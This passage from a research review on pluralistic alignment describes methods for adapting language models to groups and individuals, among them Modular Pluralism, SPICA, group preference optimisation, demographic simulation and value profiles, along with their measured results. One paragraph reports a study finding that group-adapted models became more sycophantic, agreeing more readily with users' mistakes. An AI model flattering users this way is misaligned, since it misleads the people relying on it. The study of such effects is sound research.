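- For Overton pluralism, it reads all the comments and summarises them in one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and writes an answer from it.
- For distributional pluralism, it reads one comment at a time and estimates the probability of each possible answer. The system then averages these estimates, weighted by each community's share of the population.

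Suppose three communities make up 35%, 30% and 35% of a country. After reading their comments, the main model gives "take the parent in" a probability of 40%, 50% and 70%, respectively. The average weighted by population is 53.5%.

The design works with commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain, although the third mode needs access to the model's probabilities. It also makes a missing community easier to include, because developers can train one more small model and add it without changing the main one.

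In Feng and colleagues' tests, the system's answers covered a 68.5% larger share of the relevant values on average. Human judges found its answers more pluralistic in 62.9% of comparisons with ChatGPT prompted to reflect diverse values, and found ChatGPT's more pluralistic in 17.1%. For survey questions from many countries, the system's predicted distributions of responses were 14.9% closer to the real ones.

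Modular Pluralism's advantage did not carry over to health. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) assembled about 13,100 situations and 5,400 multiple-choice questions on topics such as vaccination and organ donation, and tested Modular Pluralism with eight main models. Plain prompting covered more values than Modular Pluralism for all eight post-trained models and for six of the eight base versions. With the post-trained ChatGPT, coverage was 32% for plain prompting and 18% for Modular Pluralism. Modular Pluralism did relatively better at predicting distributions of answers, where it was sometimes the best method.

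Part of the gap comes from how it was measured. A program checked each sentence of an answer for the values it expressed, so longer answers had more chances to score. ChatGPT's prompted answers averaged about 12 sentences, compared with 5 for Modular Pluralism. Human judges also tended to prefer the prompted answers, though by a smaller margin than when GPT-4 was the judge.

The summarising step seems to lose many of the relevant values. Shetty and colleagues found that the six community models' comments together covered about 48% of them, while the final answers from post-trained main models covered between 15% and 25%. They suspect that the main model attends to comments according to their position in the prompt. They also replaced the trained community models with six copies of an ordinary model, each told to play a role relevant to the situation. The comments' coverage fell only to 44%,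 and with ten roles it rose to 49%. This suggests that training on a community's own writing adds little over a one-line role description, at least on health.

### Examples and answers from members of the group

Chen and colleagues guide a model with judgments from the group's own members. Their method, SPICA, begins with a bank of prompts. For each prompt, people rate from 1 to 5 how appropriate several kinds of reply would be, such as a refusal, a purely factual answer, or an outline of different perspectives. When a user asks a new question, the system retrieves similar prompts from the bank and shows the model which replies the user's group rated highly and which it rated poorly.

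Ordinary retrieval picks the prompts whose wording is closest to the new question. Chen and colleagues add two measures, stability and contrast, computed from the group's ratings. Stability is high when members agree about each reply. Contrast is high when each member rates some replies much higher than others, a sign that members care how the model responds.

Suppose two members rate three replies to a question about a care home. If both give 1, 3 and 5, contrast is 2.67 (the variance of each person's ratings) and stability is 0, its maximum. If one gives 1, 3 and 5 and the other gives 5, 3 and 1, contrast is still 2.67 but stability falls to −2.67. Both members care which reply is given, but they share no norm for the model to learn. The system combines contrast and stability with similarity of wording, and weights the three separately for each group so that the retrieved examples best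 predict that group's ratings.

The test involved four groups of Americans, defined by party and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. In total, 544 people gave ratings, and each prompt had ratings from at least two people in each group. New participants then compared adapted answers from GPT-4o with its ordinary ones. The table shows the average change in rating on the 5-point scale.

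| Group | Retrieval by wording only | SPICA |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

Retrieval by wording made answers worse for both Republican groups, even though it used their own ratings. The overall average would have hidden this because it was slightly positive. SPICA slightly improved answers for every group compared with the ordinary model, though non-religious Democrats did better with the simpler method. These effects are tiny, and only the 0.16 improvement for non-religious Republicans was statistically significant. On a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, none of the methods reliably helped.

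Chen and colleagues also adapted the models to the pooled ratings of all four groups, and a third of the participants rated the resulting answers. GPT-4o's best shared version gained 0.11 points, compared with 0.07 for its best group-specific version. For Llama, the gains were 0.20 and 0.005. Different people rated the two kinds of answer and the samples were small, so these results do not show that shared adaptation is better, but they give no sign that adapting to these groups pleased people more than adapting to everyone.

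Both methods so far need new text or ratings for each group they serve. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2024), in *Group Preference Optimization*, try to reduce that need by learning from many groups how preferences tend to fit together. They add a small module to a language model and train it as follows:

1. Choose one of the training groups at random and split its recorded preferences into two parts.
2. Show the module the first part, as context.
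3. Have it predict the second part, and adjust it to reduce the errors.
4. Repeat with other groups and other splits.

After training, the module can predict the preferences of a group it has never seen from only a few of that group's answers. If a new country's respondents stress obedience in children and respect for elders, the module can predict a high score for "take the parent in", because those preferences occurred together in other countries. Developers can use the predicted scores to choose the best of several candidate answers, or in place of an ordinary reward model's scores during training.

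In Zhao and colleagues' tests with US demographic groups and with countries, the method matched opinions better than fine-tuning or putting examples in the prompt, and it needed fewer answers from each group. The tests used multiple-choice opinion questions, and the researchers leave other formats to future work. The method should do worse for a group whose combination of preferences did not appear in any training group. Zhao and colleagues also tested it on individuals, so the technique is not limited to groups.

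### Several views within each group

A community model or a set of shared examples represents each group with a single set of views. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to represent disagreement inside groups too. Their three-stage method estimates how people in a country would answer a survey question without using any survey answers.

The method first divides the country into groups. It always uses age and gender, and a language model selects whichever of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant to the question. It then estimates the size of each group from public statistics. If 20% of adults are over 65, half are women and 30% are Catholic, it estimates that Catholic women over 65 make up 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3% of adults. This calculation treats the attributes as independent, which they often are not, so a language model then removes combinations it flags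 as implausible.

Second, a language model invents a typical person for each group and writes several perspectives that people with the same profile might hold. For the question about the parent, one Catholic woman over 65 might emphasize family duty, while another might dread burdening her children. Third, a model predicts a distribution of answers from each perspective. The method averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

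Wu and colleagues tested this with four models, on 28,763 country–question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA and on the health questions that Shetty and colleagues had drawn from it. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than with Modular Pluralism. The distances, from 0.24 to 0.33, are still large, roughly the gap between the Japanese and American publics on a similar measure.

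Using several perspectives per group helped substantially. With one of the models, using only one raised the distance for countries from 0.21 to 0.31. Wu and colleagues also checked the subgroups, rebuilding real distributions for 79% of them from individual survey records. Using a single perspective raised the distance there from 0.27 to 0.38. Some errors about different groups did cancel out, since the full method's error was larger for subgroups than for countries, but the subgroup results show that this was not the only reason the method succeeded.

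Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better overall than weighting groups by size, which makes the method's success harder to interpret. Public opinion depends on how many people belong to each group, so weighting by size should help if the estimates for every group are accurate. Wu and colleagues found that the estimates tended to be worse for larger groups, but could not establish why. Their method also relies on language models to choose attributes, filter out implausible groups and generate members for the rest. Each of these steps can introduce stereotypes, and the filter can remove a real minority altogether.

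### Flattening and caricature

A model can misrepresent the differences between groups even when it is fairly accurate about each one. Suppose 40% of adults in one country and 60% in another would take a parent in. If one model estimates 50% for both countries and another estimates 30% and 70%, both models are off by 10 points for each country. A test that scores each country separately would rate them equally, even though the first model erases the difference between the countries and the second doubles it.

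*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) calls these errors flattening and caricature, and proposes a measure that compares the differences between countries in a model's answers with those in human data. It reports tests of four models with three prompting methods on two survey topics. One prompting method flattened countries most in every combination of model and topic, and standard scores favoured that method most often. Researchers who choose a method by average accuracy may therefore choose one that makes countries look alike.

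Training on real survey answers does not remove the problem. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and used language models to turn their survey answers into realistic dilemmas, each with a reply the respondent would probably favour and one they would not. In one dilemma, a farmer in Zimbabwe asks whether caring for elderly parents may come before military service. The resulting dataset, PLURAL, contains about 500,000 such comparisons. They used it to train separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

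Each of these models answered 900 dilemmas, and another language model scored the answers on GLOBE, a framework that rates societies from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. Training reduced the average gap between a model's scores and its target country's by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Merely telling the model the user's country reduced the gap by at most 6.3%.

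Yet the five trained models stayed close to one another. The real profiles of the five countries differ by an average of 0.494 points per dimension, but the trained models differed by only 0.089, or 18% as much. The models could improve and still differ this little because much of the improvement may come from a shift that they all share. For example, if two countries score 3 and 4 on a dimension and the original model scores 5, trained models at 4.3 and 4.5 are both closer to their targets, but the gap between them is 0.2 instead of 1.

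For India, training reduced the model's average distance from the country's profile from 1.304 to 0.943, which is still almost twice the average distance between the five countries. GLOBE is an imperfect measure here because its country scores come from middle managers, not the public.

The data contained the differences between countries. A simple classifier could tell which of the five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time using their generated comparisons, compared with 89% using the original survey answers. The training method appears to be at least partly responsible for the loss of these differences. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the models to imitate the favoured replies instead of using direct preference optimization, the models kept 23% of the real spread after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

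Describing a group in the prompt can fail more badly. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) selected pairs of groups that disagreed strongly in human data on political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites. They asked models to answer as members of each group, and checked whether the pairs that differed most among people also differed most in the models' answers. The reported correlations, which would be 1 if the models preserved the pattern perfectly, ranged from −0.37 for GPT-4o on websites to 0.30 for a small Qwen base model on political opinions. Choosing only pairs with strong disagreement tends to weaken the correlation, so the models may do better across all pairs. But the negative values mean that some models separated the most divided groups less than others.

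Longer descriptions of people did not help. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues added education, decision style and background to age and gender, the models' internal representations of different people became more alike, by 59% in one large Qwen model. Similar representations need not produce similar answers, but longer descriptions also did worse in a practical test. When predicting whether people would respond to brands' posts and marketing emails, models were right 62% of the time on average with only age and gender, and 53% or less with detailed customer profiles.

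Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of attributes matters more than their number. Adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender reduced the distance between their model's answers and people's by 0.199 on health questions, but by only 0.023 on the wider set of questions. Religion clearly matters to many medical decisions, but less to a question about trade.

### Whose values stand for the group

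Describing a group's values accurately doesn't settle whether a model should act on them. Agarwal and colleagues' training barely changed the models' scores for gender equality. They suggest that existing safety training may have limited the change, because matching some countries more closely would mean endorsing unequal rights to work for men and women, a view that some survey respondents in their dataset hold. If a woman in one of those countries asked whether to give up her job to care for a parent, a model that followed the national average could advise her against her own interests.

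Chen and colleagues warn that dividing people by politics or religion may make each group more satisfied while society grows more fragmented, and that communities with their own AI tools could become echo chambers. They chose party and religion because opinions differ along those lines and recruitment was easy, but they say that culture or community might be safer bases for real systems.

Adapting a model to a group can also change behaviour unrelated to the group's opinions. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used prompts that gave no hint of the user's background to test models before and after they were trained to represent a group. The training changed the models' sycophancy, and the size and kind of change depended on the group. Two communities could each receive a model that matches their opinions well, but one model might agree much more readily with a user's mistakes. Tests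 that measure only opinion match would not detect this difference.

Judging a group-level model also requires choosing a standard. Agarwal and colleagues showed 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan answers from different models, without saying which was which, and asked which answer better reflected values common in their country. The chance that a judge picked the trained model over the original was 72% in India and 71% in Japan, while the 58% in Brazil could have been luck. One Indian judge called a suggestion to keep a family in touch through a WhatsApp group "quintessentially Indian". The researchers avoided asking about personal agreement because their judges, who were disproportionately young and male, could not represent a whole country. A judge could therefore recognise an answer as typical of India and still want different advice about their own parent.

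## The case for accommodating individuals

A model can accurately predict what most people in India think about ageing parents and still give poor advice to one person there. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) propose aligning systems with each person's values instead, which they call individualistic alignment. The term does not imply individualism, and such a system should serve a user who puts family duty first as faithfully as one who puts independence first.

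Advocates of accommodating individuals object that in group-level work, researchers choose the categories in advance, such as countries, personality types or writing styles. Sorting people this way ignores differences within each category and can lead a model to apply stereotypes. It also leaves out anything the researchers did not think to include. For example, a system that sorts users by age and nationality can't account for the fact that someone distrusts care homes because they used to work in one.

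Jiang and colleagues would have a system infer an individual's general values from their statements and choices, then use those values to predict what the person would want in a new situation. If a user has said that they never borrow money from relatives and that adults should be free to make their own mistakes, the system might infer that they value independence. It might then begin its advice about a parent's care with ways for the parent to stay in their own home. Language models in 2024 made such inferences only moderately well, picking the statement a person had chosen 55% to 65% of the time, so the argument is mainly about what developers should aim for.

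### From overlapping groups to single people

Supporters of group-level accommodation can reply that developers should use finer categories, but the system then needs data on each combination of attributes. Everyone belongs to several groups, whose typical answers may conflict. Suppose 30% of adults in a woman's country would take an ageing parent in, but 70% of people who share her religion would. The midpoint of 50% describes her no better, because people of her religion in her country may differ from both larger groups. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the usual weighted average of groups is valid only when the groups do not overlap.

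The number of groups grows quickly as traits are combined. Five age bands, two genders, six religions and ten countries make 600 groups, so a survey of 1,500 people has an average of 2.5 people in each. That is far too few to show disagreement within a group reliably. If 60% of a group would take their parent in, two randomly chosen members would give the same answer 52% of the time, making the group look unanimous. Reducing the margin of error to about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 people per group, or 60,000 in total.

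These 600 cells still leave out education, occupation and whether someone has ever cared for a sick relative. Adding three levels of education and an urban-rural split makes 3,600 cells, more than twice the number of people in the survey. Thirty-three yes-or-no attributes have about 8.6 billion combinations, more than the number of people alive. If groups are divided finely enough, each becomes a single individual, but the survey has too little data to describe individuals.

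Partial pooling, a statistical method that Wu and Bodhwani recommend for sparse groups, partly remedies this by combining a small cell's result with that of a larger group. Suppose both respondents in a cell would take their parent in, while 60% of the larger group would. If the method gives the larger group the weight of 20 respondents, the estimate for the cell is (2 × 100% + 20 × 60%) / 22, or about 64%. This is much more sensible than 100%, but it comes almost entirely from the larger group. If the people in the cell really are unusual, pooling hides this until the survey reaches more of them.

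A single person is the smallest possible group, so describing individuals is difficult and requires a different kind of data. A typical opinion survey asks many people a few questions each, whereas an individual-level system needs many answers from one person. The dataset that Jiang and colleagues built from the World Values Survey has an average of 242 statements about values per respondent. With that much information, a system can rely less on guesses based on a person's age or religion. It still needs data from other people to learn which values tend to occur together, but it can use those patterns without assigning anyone to a preset group.

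### What users could gain

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, set out the wider case for personalisation. An ordinary language model predicts each word from the words before it. A personalised one, in their definition, predicts it from those words and from the user:

ordinary model: p(next word | previous words)

personalised model: p(next word | previous words, user)

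One list of the possible benefits of personalisation was compiled from research on language models, recommender systems and social media, without new tests of personalised models. Several of these benefits would be useful even if everyone had the same values. A model with information about its user could need fewer messages to work out a request, take account of their medical history or budget, and understand their dialect.

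Other benefits arise because people's values differ. Kirk and colleagues cite an earlier system that prioritised Western, especially American, customs when asked what a wedding looks like. A personalised model could start from the user's own customs and beliefs. It could also serve people with opposing worldviews without treating either worldview as the standard, and help users feel that the technology is their own.

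The most political benefit claimed for personalisation is that it would shift influence from developers to users. Kirk and colleagues describe ordinary alignment as a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which typically fewer than 100 people give feedback under guidelines written by a few developers and researchers. Personalisation would let far more people shape how models behave. One user among a hundred million has almost no effect on the answers they receive when they vote on a model's principles, but could change those answers a lot through their own settings.

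However, a user's settings influence only the answers that user receives, so a brother's settings give him no say in what a chatbot tells his sister about their parent. Developers still choose the default behaviour and decide what users may change. If a system infers someone's values without telling them, its answers depend on that person, but they haven't decided anything. The claim is therefore strongest for systems that let users state or correct their values.

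### Four versions of the proposal

In the simplest version, users write their own settings, such as "I value my independence, and I want you to challenge me when I act out of guilt." The developer adds this text to every conversation, and users can read and edit it. Kirk and colleagues associate such explicit signals with a conscious, reflective choice. But people may not know which of their values matter until a difficult question comes up, and many will never open the settings page.

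A second version infers values from conversation. It takes less effort from users and can pick up priorities they would not think to write down, but it can also misread them. A user who asks about care homes every night may want reassurance that they don't need one. A written value profile, like the one Sorensen proposed in 2025, could reduce such mistakes if the system showed it to the user for correction. Kirk and colleagues also consider profiling and invasion of privacy more likely when a system learns about users by inference.

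The third version learns a reward model for each person. The models behind Freedman's jurors, for example, use a shared set of dimensions but weight them differently for each person. Suppose the dimensions are family duty and independence. "Move your parent in" scores 0.9 on duty and 0.2 on independence, while "hire a carer" scores 0.5 and 0.8. A user who weights duty at 0.8 and independence at 0.2 gives the first answer 0.76 and the second 0.56, and so prefers moving the parent in. A user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives them 0.41 and 0.71, and so prefers hiring a carer.

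Dimensions learned from real data are harder to interpret. Wu and Bodhwani note that a learned component may predict choices well without corresponding to any stable value, which makes it hard for users to check or correct. A system can also have a reward model for each person and still not give personal answers. Freedman's jurors, for example, choose one answer for everyone.

The fourth version sets limits on the other three. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, and no tier may override one above it. The law comes first and rules out personalising a model to incite genocide, for example. Each company then adds its own rules, so one might allow a model with far-left or far-right values while another allows only centrist positions. Users choose within those limits. They could ask a chatbot to put family duty first when advising them about a parent, for example, but not to help them take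 the parent's savings.

This last version is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require society to tolerate every personal value. But it brings back part of the problem that personalisation was meant to avoid, since people with different values must still agree on the limits. They have less to agree on than if everyone had to share the same answers, but where the limits are set can matter a great deal. If a company allows only centrist politics, users outside the centre have little freedom on the questions where they differ most from the default.

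### Whether personalisation is a form of pluralism

Researchers disagree about whether accommodating individuals belongs to pluralistic alignment. Jiang and colleagues call their proposal a "maximal version" of it. Sorensen and colleagues list customisation as an important application of steerable pluralism, and Ziems and colleagues classify personalisation as steerable pluralism because it steers a model to a particular user's values. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) also associates steerable pluralism with "user sovereignty". Wu and Bodhwani exclude personalisation because a correct prediction about one user is not evidence that a system represents disagreement.

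The definition of steerable pluralism partly supports the first side, since one person's values can be the perspective a model follows. But Sorensen and colleagues apply the definition to a set of perspectives, and a model built for a single user meets it if the set contains only that user. Few people would call such a model pluralistic. The term better fits a system that can serve many people with different values.

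Wu and Bodhwani's argument is correct about a single user, and a high average across users can also mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 users would take their parent in and 20 would not. A system that predicts "take the parent in" for everyone is right 80% of the time but doesn't represent any of the disagreement among users.

But individual accuracy limits how wrong a system can be about a population. If it predicts the wrong answer for 20% of people, its estimate of the share who favour any answer can be off by at most 20 percentage points. The system in the example reaches that limit, because it predicts 100% support when the true figure is 80%. A model can match a population's overall shares while misjudging most of its members, so accurate predictions for individuals are stronger evidence than matching shares, provided the people tested are representative of the population. Wu and Bodhwani accept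 that researchers can check individual models against population data under such conditions, but a company's paying subscribers would rarely be representative.

Personalisation fits Overton pluralism least well, since advice based only on a user's own values leaves out other reasonable views. Kirk and colleagues point out that a model could also be personalised to present several viewpoints, which would suit someone who asks for them. But a developer who wants every user to see the range of views cannot rely on personal settings.

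### Conflict and change within one person

An objection of principle is that one person's values can also conflict and change over time, so a single profile may hide differences within a person, much as a group average can hide differences among its members. The user with the ageing parent may value both family duty and independence. They may also have promised at 30 never to use a care home, and want to break that promise at 55.

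Such conflicts are common. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) examined 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations and found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice. They answer the objection by following the user's own ranking of values. A questionnaire measures how important each of 19 values is to a person, relative to that person's average. For each request, a language model rates the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies importance by relevance and steers the answer towards the two values with the highest products. The figures below are an invented example for a question about a parent's care.

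| Value | Importance to the user | Relevance to the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for family | 1.2 | 1 | **1.2** |
| Independence | 0.9 | 1 | **0.9** |
| Personal security | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Achievement | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The system can use the ranking to play down achievement. But the two selected values are the ones in conflict, and the ranking gives little indication of how much independence this user should give up for their parent.

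*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that a system should help a person manage such conflict. Its example is someone who works to support their family but whose long hours begin to harm family life, so the immediate aim of earning more conflicts with the commitment behind it. The proposal measures how differently the two would guide the person's actions, adds up the conflict over time, and limits how much of it a system may cause. An assistant might therefore point out the conflict before helping to schedule another weekend shift, whereas a system that looked only at each request would keep adding shifts.

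There is also good evidence that people's choices change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Over at least three sessions within about two weeks, participants gave a different answer from their usual one to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time on average. Even a system that always predicted each person's usual answer would therefore have been wrong that often on those questions.

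Poole and Jahanbakhsh answer that values are more stable than preferences, a view they take from cultural psychology. The kidney study is partly compatible with this. People changed their answers more often when they found the choice difficult, as one would expect if their values were fixed and the options were nearly balanced. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose scores for two patients differ by 0.2 will give different answers on two occasions about half the time, compared with about 9% of the time if the scores differ by 3.

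However, some participants seemed to change how they decided. Those with stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, either because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, so they suggest asking people for their reasons. The distinction matters because a system should learn from a considered change of mind but ignore changes caused by fatigue.

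Models trained on a person's own earlier choices predicted even participants whose choices were inconsistent better than a model trained on everyone's answers. The personal models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable, but the pooled model did worse for both groups. The pooled model also had a different design, so pooling may not be the only reason it did worse.

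Over longer periods, some changes in a person's behavior are temporary lapses, while others reflect lasting changes in values. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) argues that people often compromise in the short term but tend to return to their values. It gives the example of an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client on a manager's instructions. A system that updated the employee's profile after one such week would wrongly conclude that they valued honesty less. The system would still need to update when changes last, or it would hold a 55-year-old to a promise made at 30.

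In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider the harder case of a person whose preferences change. If someone changes their mind because they have learned more, a system can aim for what they would want when well informed. But preferences also change because people drift, choose a new way of life, or adapt to bad circumstances. A daughter whose family never gave her a choice may come to prefer staying at home as a carer. More information doesn't settle whether her earlier or later preferences should count.

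One response is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as a small population and combine their preferences. This requires an aggregation rule, with the same difficulties as a rule for four siblings, and no one can consult the future selves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that it ignores the practical unity of a person. The person who made the promise at 30 and regrets it at 55 is also the one who will live with the decision to keep or break it. This gives them an authority to settle the conflict that no sibling has in a dispute with the others.

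Their alternative is an assistant that remains uncertain about its user's values, admits when a choice is hard, and lets those values change without pushing them in any direction. Such an assistant would remind the user of the promise, ask whether it still matters to them, and explain what each option involves. It would start the conversation from the profile but let the user overrule it.

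## How much a person's group reveals about that person's values

An assistant that starts from a profile of a user's values needs information to build it. When a new user asks whether to take in an ageing parent, the assistant may have only the user's country, age and gender. If members of a group mostly share the same values, these facts are a good start, and a system that adapts to groups will suit most of their members. If members differ widely, the assistant has to learn about the user directly.

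How much a group label reveals depends partly on what researchers try to predict. Answers to survey questions about religion, family or politics reflect a person's values fairly directly. A choice between two chatbot answers depends largely on taste, such as whether someone likes long replies. Ratings of whether a remark is offensive depend on both values and sensitivity to harsh language. A group label may therefore predict people's values fairly well even if it is a poor predictor of their taste in chatbot answers.

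### Answers to a values survey

Jiang and colleagues tested this on values with IndieValueCatalog, a dataset they built from the World Values Survey. It records 93,279 respondents' answers to 253 questions as statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". They held out 800 respondents for testing. For each one, a language model received some of the person's statements, facts about their background, or both, and had to pick the person's answers to 39 other questions on 13 topics. They ran the test with three different sets of 39 questions and averaged the results.

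| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 of the person's statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| Most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B, demographics only | 67.4% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B, 200 of the person's statements | 73.5% |
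| Vote among the most similar respondents | **73.7%** |

GPT-4o predicted a person's answers about as well from their demographics as from 50 of their own statements. But it used both kinds of information poorly. Predicting the most common answer in the dataset for every respondent was right 65.0% of the time, more often than GPT-4o with 200 statements. A vote among the respondents whose other answers were most like the person's was right 73.7% of the time.

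These simple methods have an advantage because they use tens of thousands of other people's answers to the same question, while GPT-4o had only general knowledge. Jiang and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by training Llama 3.1 8B on other respondents' answers. With demographics only, the trained model beat predicting the most common answer by 2.5 percentage points. A version trained and tested on people's statements beat it by 8.5 points. A person's background revealed something about their values, but 200 of their own answers, which few users would ever give an assistant, improved predictions more than three times as much.

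The benefit of a person's own answers also varied by topic and test format. With 200 statements, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 72.8% on religious questions, presumably because people's religious answers tend to be correlated, but did not rise on economic questions. The scores in the table come from a version of the test that merges similar answers. When models had to pick the exact answer, GPT-4o did better with demographics alone (40.7%) than with 200 statements (35.6%), and always choosing the most common answer again did better than both (48.7%).

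Demographics still help with models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertIVS*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the survey answers of 480 people in 12 countries into written profiles. They then hid one of 13 areas of values, such as religion or migration, and had the model predict the person's answers in that area from the rest of the profile. It was right 57.4% of the time, and 54.8% when the researchers also removed the demographics. When the profile already covered the area in question, removing the demographics lowered accuracy only from 90.8% to 90.5%. Demographics seem to substitute for evidence about a person's values, and to add little once that evidence is available. These scores are not comparable with those of Jiang and colleagues, because hiding a whole area makes the task harder, while accepting any answer in the right range, as this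 test does, makes it easier.

Much more information about a person has sometimes added surprisingly little. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) studied "digital twins", language models that imitate one person using that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from political attitudes to luxury consumption, so only some of the outcomes concern values. They scored each prediction by how close it came to the person's real answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

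| Information given to the model | Closeness to the person's answer | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in closeness between the demographic version and the full twin could be chance. But it is easy to score well on closeness, since random answers score 0.629 and a guess near the middle of the scale is never far off. Correlation measures how well a model predicts which people will answer higher than others. On that measure the full twins did about a third better than demographics, though Peng and colleagues note that a correlation of 0.2 is only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar result for twins from the same source, with a score of 0.765 for demographics alone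 and 0.757 for 500 answers, but it could not rule out that using the answers improved correlation.

Interviews may reveal more than questionnaires. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites an earlier project in which models imitated people based on interviews with them. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, these models scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 when given only demographics. Both scores are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. Peng and colleagues caution that the interviews may have covered the same subjects as the test questions, which would make the answers easier to predict.

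### Weak clues about a person, strong clues about an average

Surveys show large differences between countries, but demographics help little in predicting an individual's values. For example, suppose 60% of one group would take in an ageing parent, compared with 40% of another group of the same size. That 20-point difference would matter to a government planning care homes. But a model that always predicted the majority answer in a person's group would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no information about the person's group.

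Statisticians express this as a share of variance. When a share p of people answer yes, the variance of their answers is p × (1 − p). For the two groups together, half say yes, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within each group it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Group membership therefore explains 0.01 of the 0.25, or 4% of the variance, and the other 96% is disagreement within the groups.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, use the same reasoning to explain why earlier studies disagree about the value of demographic data. They divide each person's judgment of an item into three parts:

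judgment = general reaction to the item + shift typical of the person's background + individual remainder

Demographic data can help a model estimate the shift but tells it nothing about the remainder. If the model predicts the average judgment of n people, its expected error is:

expected squared error = error in estimating the first two parts + σ²/n

Here σ² is the variance of the individual remainders. Some people react more strongly than their background would suggest and others less, so these differences tend to cancel out as n grows, while the shift remains because everyone in the group shares it.

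In the example of the ageing parent, σ² is 0.24. A model that ignores groups predicts 50% for everyone, which is 10 points off for either group and adds 0.1² = 0.01 to its squared error. The table shows the results for a model that predicts the average answer of people from one of the groups.

| People averaged | Squared error without the group | Squared error with the group | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
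| 1 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.0124 | 0.0024 | 81% |

The group label carries the same information in every row. It looks almost useless for predicting one person but very useful for predicting the average of 100 people, because averaging removes most of the other error. The formula assumes that the differences between individuals that the label doesn't explain are unrelated to one another. If members of a group share an influence that the data does not record, such as the same preacher, averaging does not remove it.

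Wang and colleagues tested this account on three datasets in which several people rated the same texts or conversations for offensiveness. A single demographic trait explained at most 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same item in one dataset, and at most 1.7% and 2.6% in the other two. Two raters agreed between 63% and 71% of the time overall. Pairs from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups.

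Groups can differ considerably on average even when such figures are small. In the example, two people from the same group give the same answer 52% of the time, and two people from different groups do so 48% of the time. Agreement differs by only 4 points, although the groups' averages are 20 points apart. Likewise, if two groups of equal size lie on either side of 50% and membership explains 6.2% of the variance, their averages are about 25 points apart.

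Wang and colleagues asked nine language models to rate items as particular people would, with and without those people's demographics. When the models also reasoned about how a rater's background might matter, their predictions of average ratings improved but their predictions of individual ratings barely changed, as expected. Accuracy on individual ratings went from 58.7% to 58.8%, while squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.235 for demographic groups and from 0.191 to 0.128 for all raters of an item together. Training four smaller models had a similar effect, making individual predictions slightly worse and averages better.

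Part of the improvement for all raters together may have little to do with differences between groups. A model that sees only the text will tend to give the same answer for every rater. If it labels a text "offensive" for everyone when 60% of people would agree, its average is 40 points too high. Describing a different rater each time makes its answers vary, which could bring the average closer to the truth even if the descriptions were uninformative. The models' direct estimates of how the general public would react also improved, although one rater's background should not affect those estimates.

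A person's own ratings clearly help predict what that person will find offensive. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how individuals perceive texts. Adding gender, age, race and education to the training did not significantly improve predictions, but training on a person's own earlier ratings improved them by a relatively large margin.

### Country and political outlook

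The 4% in the example varies by label. Of the usual labels, country reveals the most about values. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) used the World Values Survey to compare groups that differed in one trait at a time, and measured how far apart their answers were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence was 0.478 for country, 0.288 for education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender.

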